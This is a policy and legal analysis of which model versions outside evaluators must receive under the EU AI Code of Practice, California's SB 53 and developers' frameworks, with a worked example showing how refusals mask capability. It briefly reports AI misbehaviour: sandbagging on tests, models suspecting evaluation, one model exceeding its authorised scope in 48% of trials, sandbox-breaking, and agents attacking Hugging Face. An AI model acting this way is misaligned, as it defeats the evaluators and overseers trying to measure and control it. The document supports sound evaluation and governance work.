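# Which Model Versions Outside Evaluators Must Receive: EU Rules, Government Testing Agreements and Developers' Own Frameworks

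## The versions of a model and why the choice changes the result

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who test its models. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are non-profits, such as METR, or private firms. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable of their day, to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. Some testing happens before launch. The AI Security Institute, METR and an evaluator called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

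"The model" can mean any of the many versions a developer holds at once, some with every safeguard in place and some with hardly any. An evaluator testing one version may find a serious danger that an equally skilled evaluator testing another misses completely. The value of a law, agreement or company policy on outside testing therefore depends on which version the evaluator gets.

### How a developer builds the release version

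Development starts with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and most of what the model will ever contain about chemistry or software enters here. The result is awkward to use. If somebody types a question, it may well continue with more questions. Instruction training turns it into an assistant: the developer shows it requests carried out well and rewards good answers until it does what users ask, harmful things included. Refusal training, also known as harmlessness training, then teaches it to decline some of those requests. (Real training runs often mix these stages, so the order is a simplification.)

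All of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The remaining safeguards are outside the weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words, can include instructions to be cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. Account controls limit who may use what, and the company applies them by verifying certain customers, watching for misuse and closing accounts. The release version is the model as customers get it, with all these safeguards in place.

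Products with the same weights can have very different outer layers, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead if it concerns cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 if it concerns biology.

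### Where the other versions branch off

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may have most of the final model's knowledge but little of its caution.

A helpful-only version is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, so it answers whatever it can. A developer can make one by leaving out refusal training or by training a finished model to stop refusing.

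"Pre-mitigation version" is a wider and vaguer term. It covers any version that lacks some or all of the developer's safeguards, whether they were never applied or were later removed. One example is a helpful-only model. Another is the finished model with its classifiers switched off, which may still refuse many requests. Fine-tunable access gives the evaluator the right to make new versions by training the model further on data of its own choosing. This training usually runs on the developer's servers, so the weights stay with the developer.

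A promise of a model with "safeguards off" can refer to more than one version. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards", and in the next paragraph it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" too. These cannot be the same condition, because elsewhere the card says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it lacks some outer filters but keeps its refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result for an older model "without production safeguards". This most naturally means that the controls around the product were off while the weights were the usual ones, but the phrase alone doesn't settle it.

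So a company could promise evaluators "a version without safeguards", give them a model like Mythos, and still keep its promise under its own definition of the phrase. The evaluators would then be testing a model that still refuses many of the questions.

### Which version suits which test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they need the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so Anthropic measured capability with the helpful-only version, which performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need. Two months later the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation.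 Anthropic called that result inconclusive because scores on the test had bunched near the top and the people to be persuaded were simulated. The caveat is fair, but the score is still a warning sign that Anthropic could not have obtained from a model that refused.

Tests of safeguards, by contrast, need the full release stack, because they measure whether an attacker can get past the defences. A helpful-only model is no use here because it lacks the defences being tested. It also helps if the evaluator can switch single layers off and on. When an attack fails, the evaluator can then find out whether the classifier stopped it or the model would have refused anyway. This matters because a product that relies entirely on one classifier is less secure than its block rate suggests.

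Tests of the model's own tendencies, such as lying, cheating on tasks or going beyond its instructions, call for the weights that the developer will actually deploy. A helpful-only model has been through different training, so its behaviour, good or bad, may not carry over to the product. The outer filters can be removed, and often should be, because they could hide the behaviour being tested. OpenAI's result came from a test of this kind, which measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If a tester ran such a test through Fable, part of the record would describe Opus's behaviour whenever the classifiers stepped in.

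The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier than the model the company will release and resemble it. Nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be. A similar model will often be good enough for a capability test, but it is riskier for a test of tendencies, because developers try to correct bad tendencies late in training. Testing the right version doesn't solve every problem either. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

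Evaluators fine-tune a model for two reasons. The first is to avoid underestimating it, because ordinary prompting may fail to bring out an ability that a little extra training would reveal. Evaluators call bringing out a model's full ability elicitation, and they worry in particular about sandbagging, where a model performs below its real level on a test. The second reason is to learn what other people could do with the weights. Someone who stole them would face no classifiers or account controls and could train the refusals away. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. A fine-tuned result is therefore close to a forecast for an open-weight model, but more of a worst case for a closed model behind good security.

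The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more of these models than most evaluators, has asked for nearly all of this. Its post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, concluded that good evaluations require a helpful-only version, the version the company will deploy, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. The list is sensible because each item lets evaluators answer a question that the others leave open.

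### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 questions about hazardous topics, such as making a pathogen more dangerous. The model is able to answer 60% of them. It refuses 70%, and whether it refuses a question is unrelated to whether it could have answered. The evaluator and the developer have agreed that a score above 50% should raise an alarm.

If *a* is the share the model can answer and *r* the share it refuses, the score is

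score = *a* × (1 − *r*)

The release version scores 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. The helpful-only version refuses nothing and scores 60%. If the evaluator fine-tunes the helpful-only version on relevant material, and this teaches it, or elicits from it, the answers to 30% of the 400 questions it had been getting wrong, it gains 120 correct answers.

| Version tested | Refused | Answered correctly | Score | Alarm at 50%? |
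|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release version | 700 | 180 | 18% | No |
| Helpful-only version | 0 | 600 | 60% | Yes |
| Helpful-only version, fine-tuned | 0 | 720 | 72% | Yes |

The release version refuses 70% of the questions, so even a model that could answer all of them would score only 30%, which is too low to reach the warning threshold.

In this example, the evaluator can correct for the refusals by dividing the 18% score by the 30% of questions the model answered, which gives 60%. This works only because the example assumes that refusals are unrelated to ability. A real evaluator can't be sure of that, since refusal training may have the most effect on the questions the model could answer best, or on those it would have got wrong. Without the assumption, the evaluator knows only that the model answered 180 questions correctly, answered 120 incorrectly and refused 700. The model's true ability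 could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, and the alarm threshold is in the middle of that range.

Customers will only ever use the release version, and its 18% score measures how the safeguards perform against someone who doesn't try to get around them. An attacker who finds a trick that cuts the refusal rate from 70% to 10% raises the score to 54%. From the helpful-only score, the developer can see how much depends on the safeguards holding, and therefore how good they need to be.

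Fine-tuning can change the result for a weaker model, though it doesn't in the table, where the model crosses the threshold without it. A weaker model might be able to answer 45% of the questions. Its release version would score 13.5% and its helpful-only version 45%, so both would pass. The same proportional gain from fine-tuning as in the table would raise the score to 61.5%, which is over the threshold. An evaluator who had the helpful-only version but no right to fine-tune it would therefore have reported no problem.

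A similar refusal problem arose when outside testers ran the release version of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable outcomes. The model refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The product flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. It recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the response, so a team that read only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus's work. The testers accounted for this by comparing Fable with other models both on the tasks it had done alone and on those where Opus had contributed.

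### How deep the access goes

Evaluators also need to know what they may do with the version they receive, which is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning or limited access to the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods as follows.

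| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test the commercial product once it is on sale |
| Black-box | Query the model before release and read its outputs; sample checkpoints from training; sample a helpful-only model; read the raw chain of thought; switch input and output classifiers on or off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on custom data; change how the model picks its next word; see the scores and probabilities it gives to possible next words; see some internal activity; see how the classifiers respond |
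| White-box | View and change internal activity, training signals and raw scores in full; fine-tune with a custom loss function; inspect and test the classifiers on their own |

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A loss function is the formula that defines what counts as an error in training. An evaluator who can set the loss function controls how the model learns as well as what it learns from.

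The helpful-only model is in the black-box row because an outsider using it still only types questions and reads answers. A developer who offers "black-box access" might therefore mean just the product or a model that refuses nothing. In the worked example, that choice changed the result from 18% to 60%.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues first define white-box access as including the ability to fine-tune, but then place fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box row and keep only the custom loss function for white-box. The split makes sense, because an evaluator can upload data to a developer's server without seeing the weights. But it means that "grey-box access" in another document may or may not include fine-tuning, so readers need to check how that document defines it.

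The same authors group these methods into three access levels, along with information about the model and time to test it. The lowest level includes helpful-only models, checkpoints and switchable classifiers. They think developers could already provide the middle level, which adds fine-tuning. The top level adds white-box methods. Their main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability the model has. They accept that deeper access brings security risks. They also found that no external evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models.

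### What makes a promise binding

A developer's promise of access can appear in several kinds of document. A statute binds everyone it covers, and an authority can fine or sue those who break it. A code can offer a way to comply with a statute. No developer has to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, but those that do can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A voluntary agreement depends on the parties' willingness to keep to it. A company can also make the promise in its own policy, usually a safety framework that sets out how it tests for severe risks and acts on the results, and it can rewrite that policy on its own.

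In September 2026, for example, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House agreement that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Without binding requirements, evaluators have to accept what companies offer. Companies "have all the bargaining power", Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR.

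A Californian law can make a company's own policy enforceable, though. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If it fails to comply with its own framework, only California's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

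The act makes a company's promise legally binding, but only as the company worded it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The act doesn't specify a version of the model or a minimum level of access, so a developer could comply with a framework that offers outsiders only the release version. Developers must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved when they launch a new model, which would at least show if none were.

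The developer can also change its promise, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The justification does not have to persuade anyone. A firm commitment on access now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, so a cautious lawyer might advise vagueness. But the act also removes one possible excuse for withholding a model. Making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased or helpful-only version without triggering the duties that come with a launch.

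*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois adds independent compliance audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework, unlike an evaluator testing a model, may never need access to one.

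It is uncertain how long the state laws will apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, though one of its two sponsors has published an interpretation under which more protective state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Older laws also apply to developers' conduct. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by the company's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, it relied on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for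 a problem that every major lab has identified. If California wins on the claim of misleading the public, what a company publishes about its testing could cost it money even where SB 53 does not apply.

### Four questions for every text

This suggests four questions to ask about any rule or commitment on outside testing: who is owed access, to which version, how binding the wording is, and what exceptions apply.

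A typical commitment might read, "We will give qualified evaluators appropriate access to our models before major releases." The word "will" is firm, but the company presumably judges who is qualified, so no particular evaluator can claim access. "Appropriate access to our models" could equally mean the release version or the helpful-only one, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning. The word "major" lets the company exempt its next launch by calling it minor. Under SB 53, a large developer that published this sentence would have to comply with it, but could do so by giving one friendly firm a week with the release version.

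## The EU Code of Practice: the version with the fewest safeguards

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the makers of the most advanced models. These companies must assess and reduce dangers such as a model helping somebody carry out a biological attack. The Act covers how to do this only briefly, and the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

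The chapter points to the version with the fewest safeguards, whereas the invented commitment at the end of the previous section left open which version an evaluator would get. The strength of the chapter's provision depends on a few qualifying words and a glossary.

### How outsiders come to be owed access

Appendix 3 sets the standard for testing in a full risk assessment. A Signatory (a developer that has signed the Code) must carry out this assessment at least before putting a model on the market. Quick automated checks during development don't have to meet the standard.

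Appendix 3.4 requires that the teams running the tests have "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", access to its internal activity, training signals, raw scores and chains of thought, and to the version or versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version, "if it exists".

Appendix 3.5 requires Signatories to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators also test the model "pursuant to this Appendix 3", so their tests must meet the same standards as the company's own. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, and a bracketed reference to Appendix 3.4 means that everything listed there applies to them too. Appendix 3.4 also lets a Signatory accept external evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff, which would be pointless if the appendix covered only employees.

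A developer would therefore struggle to justify giving its own team a helpful-only model while giving outside evaluators the release version. Both groups run the same tests under the same clause, so the developer would need to show a relevant difference between them, most likely in security.

The glossary narrows "as appropriate" by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Access therefore depends on whether the test needs it, not on whether the developer is comfortable giving it. Capability tests, for example, need a version that won't refuse. Under the glossary, any list after the word "including" is also a minimum, and further items may belong to it.

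An evaluator might argue that "as appropriate" doesn't apply to the version with the fewest safeguards, because the phrase comes before the list of internals and the drafters begin again with "and access to" before they reach the version. This reading seems a stretch, since a qualifier right after "including" would normally cover everything that follows. Given the glossary's definition, not much depends on which reading is right.

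### What "the model" covers

The glossary recognises that one model can have many versions. In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer that tested only its release version would therefore have assessed only part of the model. "Adequate access to the model" also includes the versions with few or no safeguards, even without the list that follows the phrase.

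The chapter also resolves a problem from the previous section, where a company could give evaluators something like Claude Mythos and call it a version without safeguards. Measure 5.1 lists training a model to refuse as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside input and output filters. If a company also has a helpful-only version, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, then a version with looser filters that still refuses does not have the fewest mitigations.

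"Fewest" refers to the number of safeguards, not their strength. One version might have a single classifier that blocks nearly everything, while another has three filters that rarely trigger. On a literal reading of the appendix, the evaluator would get the first version, which is worse for a capability test. But one of the chapter's recitals, or opening statements of principle, calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". On that approach, the evaluator should get the version whose safeguards hide the least of what the model can do.

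### After launch the wording is firmer

Measure 3.5, which is easy to confuse with Appendix 3.5, covers the period after launch. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards (again, such as a helpful-only version), and to the chains of thought of both. The qualifier "as appropriate" does not appear this time. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may give fewer people access to the version with the fewest safeguards than to the one on the market.

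So the duty is firmer after launch than before it, which seems the wrong way round, since only a test before launch can stop a dangerous release. Charnock and colleagues rely on Measure 3.5 to argue that outside evaluators should probably get these versions before launch too, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar at both stages. The argument is persuasive as policy, but as a reading of the text it is open to the objection that the drafters put "as appropriate" in the pre-launch provision and left it out of the post-launch one, presumably on purpose. That objection is much weaker if "appropriate" means what the test needs.

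### Hard cases

If no helpful-only version exists, the developer doesn't have to provide one, and Appendix 3.4 doesn't require it to build one. But the condition "if it exists" applies only to that example, so the developer must still provide whichever version has the fewest safeguards. This might be a checkpoint from before refusal training, or the finished model with its classifiers off. If that version still refuses most of the questions, the developer must do more, because Appendix 3.2 requires it to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and Appendix 3.4 requires engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower the scores. Developers can train a finished model to stop refusing, so not having a helpful-only version is mostly their choice.

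Measure 5.1 counts filtering training data as a mitigation. But a company that leaves dangerous biology out of its pretraining data has no unfiltered version unless it trains a second model, which the chapter doesn't require.

**The developer calls the access too dangerous.** This concern has some merit. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Appendix 3.4 directs Signatories to consider the security risks of "heightened model access" when they judge what is adequate, and to put suitable security measures in place for the evaluation. This suggests that they should normally protect the access instead of refusing it. An evaluator who queries a helpful-only model on the developer's servers never holds the weights. Measure 3.5 mentions other arrangements, such as testing on the developer's premises or on hardware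 that the developer supplies. A refusal is easiest to defend when the evaluator's security is weak, but such an evaluator may not count as qualified.

**The model is "similarly safe or safer".** This is the broadest exemption. The developer picks a reference model that either was on the market before the chapter came out or has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the latter case, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, must also have received a report on it. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

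- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin or a minor gain that adds no material risk;
- the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

For that risk, the developer then has no obligations to outside evaluators under either Appendix 3.5 or Measure 3.5. The developer makes this judgement itself but must justify it to the AI Office.

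The exemption should mostly help minor updates and smaller models, since a flagship that sets records is very unlikely to qualify. Its weak point is the benchmark comparison. Under the glossary, "model" in a comparison means a single version, but Appendix 2.2 doesn't specify which one. Suppose the old release version could answer 60% of the hazardous questions but refuses 70% of them, as in the worked example, and the new one could answer 90% but refuses 80%. Both score 18%. A developer that compared only the release versions would see no change, and could avoid the outside test most likely to reveal one. If it had helpful-only scores for both models, it would know of the difference and could not claim the exemption. If it had never run those tests, it might honestly know of no difference, and whether it could claim the exemption would depend on the vague requirement to leave a safety margin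 for uncertainty.

A Signatory may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and still failed to appoint any qualified ones. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The Signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain to the AI Office why it went ahead without outside evaluators.

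The exception doesn't require the developer to offer reasonable terms, so a company could in theory publish a call with conditions that no serious evaluator would accept. A purposive reading would count against such a sham, but somebody would have to notice it. A claim to have found no qualified evaluators may also be getting harder to defend, because the regulator now knows of many experienced organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office held a workshop in July 2026 on scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It selected 20 organisations to take part, partly for their record of evaluating these models well.

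The independence requirement could further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory. Many evaluators need to be paid, and workshop participants suggested changing the criteria for financial independence.

### What evaluators owe in return

To qualify under Appendix 3.5, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. After launch, Measure 3.5 bars Signatories from retaliating legally or technically against evaluators for their testing or publications, provided the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also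 follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The Signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This stops a company from studying the test questions and preparing its next model for them, but it also makes misuse of a helpful-only model harder to spot. Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails of evaluators' activity on the developer's servers as a safeguard, but a trail that recorded the content of the tests would need the evaluators' consent. The two sides will probably have to settle this in their contract.

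The access duty in Appendix 3.5 also applies "without prejudice to" the first point of Appendix 4.4, so the duty doesn't override that point. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can, or might reasonably come to, read or change unreleased model weights or the systems that control access to them. An evaluator who only sends questions to a helpful-only model can't do either, so this requirement gives the developer no reason to refuse that kind of access. It matters more for white-box work, where outsiders may come close to the weights, but even there it only delays access until the checks are complete.

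### Whether evaluators may fine-tune

The drafters named fine-tuning in two of the appendices on testing and left it out of the one on access.

| Provision | Version with the fewest safeguards | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2, elicitation | Not mentioned | An example of how to bring out the model's abilities |
| Appendix 3.3, testing safeguards | Not mentioned | An example of an attack to test against |
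| Appendix 3.4, access for evaluation teams | Listed, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators | By reference to Appendix 3.4 | By reference at most |
| Measure 3.5, access after launch | Listed without "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |

One can still argue from the provisions themselves that outside evaluators have a right to fine-tune. Their tests must comply with the whole of Appendix 3. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and testers must at least match what misusers in the relevant scenario could do. If those misusers could fine-tune the model, testers who can't do so don't meet this standard. Appendix 3.3 adds that tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate access for these evaluations, and its minimum list already includes gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights.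 It would be odd to contemplate showing outsiders gradients while denying them the shallower access of uploading a dataset for the developer's servers to train on.

The case against starts from the omission of fine-tuning from a fairly long list. The drafters had it in mind, since they mentioned it in the two preceding appendices. There, they introduced it with "such as" or "e.g.", so a Signatory may be able to reach the required standard by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with Appendix 3.2, likewise treats fine-tuning as one example among several. There is also a security risk, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because the datasets and methods that strip a model's safeguards could help attackers if they leaked.

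A subtler objection is that Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 require the Signatory to ensure that the evaluations meet the standard, but don't specify who must do the work. The company could fine-tune the model itself and let outsiders test the result. But the outsiders' findings would then depend on how hard the company had tried, and a half-hearted attempt would look much like a harmless model. The company could remove that worry by training the model on the evaluators' own data and to their instructions, but this would be very close to giving them fine-tunable access.

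*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study for the European Commission on another part of the Code, shows how lawyers might approach the gap. It follows the common methods of interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. When these methods are applied to fine-tuning, the ordinary meaning favours the developers, while the surrounding text and the purpose favour the evaluators.

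Whether outside evaluators must be allowed to fine-tune a model probably depends on proportionality, judged case by case. Testing without fine-tuning looks inadequate for an open-weight model, or for one whose developer sells fine-tuning to customers, because people who want to misuse the model could fine-tune it too. The evaluators' claim is weaker for a closed model with no such service, though it gets stronger the more harm the model could do. Evaluators have no firm entitlement to fine-tuning access, though they come close to having one to the version with the fewest safeguards.

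### How the wording developed

Under the first draft, from November 2024, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers.

The third draft followed in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The draft contained no key performance indicators. The chairs had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and they told readers not to expect indicators in the final Code either. That may help explain why the final text relies so heavily on words like "adequate" rather than numerical targets, which might have been easier to check.

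The final text of the chapter, from July 2025, has ten commitments, with the rules on access in its appendices. It replaces the earlier wording about "sufficient" testing with an undertaking to provide access, a list of what this can include and a reference to helpful-only versions. It no longer lists the AI Office as an example of a tester. The Office receives a report on the outside testing, and its power to examine a model directly comes from the Act. The change gave evaluators a clearer claim to a particular version, but it came with exceptions for similarly safe models and for developers that search for suitable evaluators and find none.

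### Matching access levels to the Code

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to say what the Code's standards mean in practice. They match their three access levels to the three standards in the glossary's definition of "appropriate":

| Access level | Standard in the glossary | Versions and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best practice | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions, switchable classifiers |
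| 2 | State of the art | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| 3 | More innovative processes | Adds fine-tuning with a custom loss function |

On this view, the minimum that Signatories must provide includes a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at the second level partly because companies have allowed it before. The third level, which includes white-box methods, goes beyond current practice.

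The paper bases its mapping on the Code requiring "appropriate" access, but Appendix 3.5 requires "adequate" access, a term the glossary doesn't define. "Appropriate" qualifies the list in Appendix 3.4, so the three standards still bear on which items evaluators should get, but they don't directly set the overall level of access. Under the Code's text, that level can be judged more simply by whether the access is enough to conduct the evaluations that Appendix 3 requires.

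Appendix 3.2 could raise the minimum access that evaluators must receive. It requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, so if that includes fine-tuning, as Charnock and colleagues believe, access without it may be inadequate for some tests. A recital likewise states that Signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The paper suggests the first access level for minor updates and models of low systemic risk, many of which might be exempt from outside evaluation anyway. Charnock and colleagues accept that best practice won't always satisfy the Code and that readers may disagree about which level fits which case.

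Tying the minimum to best practice has another drawback. The glossary defines best practice by what providers of these models accept as the best methods, so the standard could fall if they all gave outside evaluators less access. Tying the minimum to the state of the art would be safer because the glossary defines that by the forefront of research, governance and technology, which the companies don't control alone.

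### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for evaluators. In April the Commission had listed 28 names besides xAI, but the large American developers appear on both lists.

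Meta has refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta still had not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), though it did join a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission has announced. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have not signed either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers' outside testing with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, and four of the eight have not signed.

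A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to meet the Act's duties, but it has made no promise about helpful-only versions. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that adhering to the Code is an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive evidence. Inadequate safety precautions can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

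### Evidence since enforcement began

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The year between gave some reason to doubt compliance. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the chapter was published. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests.

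*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covers OpenAI's own account of how its safety work fits the Code, given on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. The AI Office was also advising Signatories on Measure 3.5 that summer, but the advice covered in *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* was about using data on how customers use a model.

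The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. One set covered "independent external model evaluations" and monitoring after launch, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, the Rhein-Zeitung reported. The AI Office was therefore questioning companies outside the Code as well as Signatories.

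The Commission has not announced any finding on whether Signatories give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside testing has continued. For example, three evaluators examined the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its November release, but their involvement alone doesn't show which version they had.

Before launch, each Signatory must send the AI Office a report describing the access it gave to its own teams and to outside evaluators, or have the outsiders supply their part directly. Officials can then see whether the company kept the helpful-only version for itself. The public has no right to this report. Signatories must publish a summary only where assessing or reducing the risk requires it, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, so a company can follow the Code without telling the public which version its evaluators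 tested.

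## The European Commission's own right to inspect a model

Under the Code of Practice, the developer picks the outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office on the access it gave them. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission itself test the model. The article applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies such as Meta that refused to sign the Code. Only the Commission can invoke it, so an evaluator such as METR would gain access this way only if the Commission appointed it.

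### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page reproduces the provision, which gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91, its power to demand documents, is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, but it doesn't have to request documents before the second.

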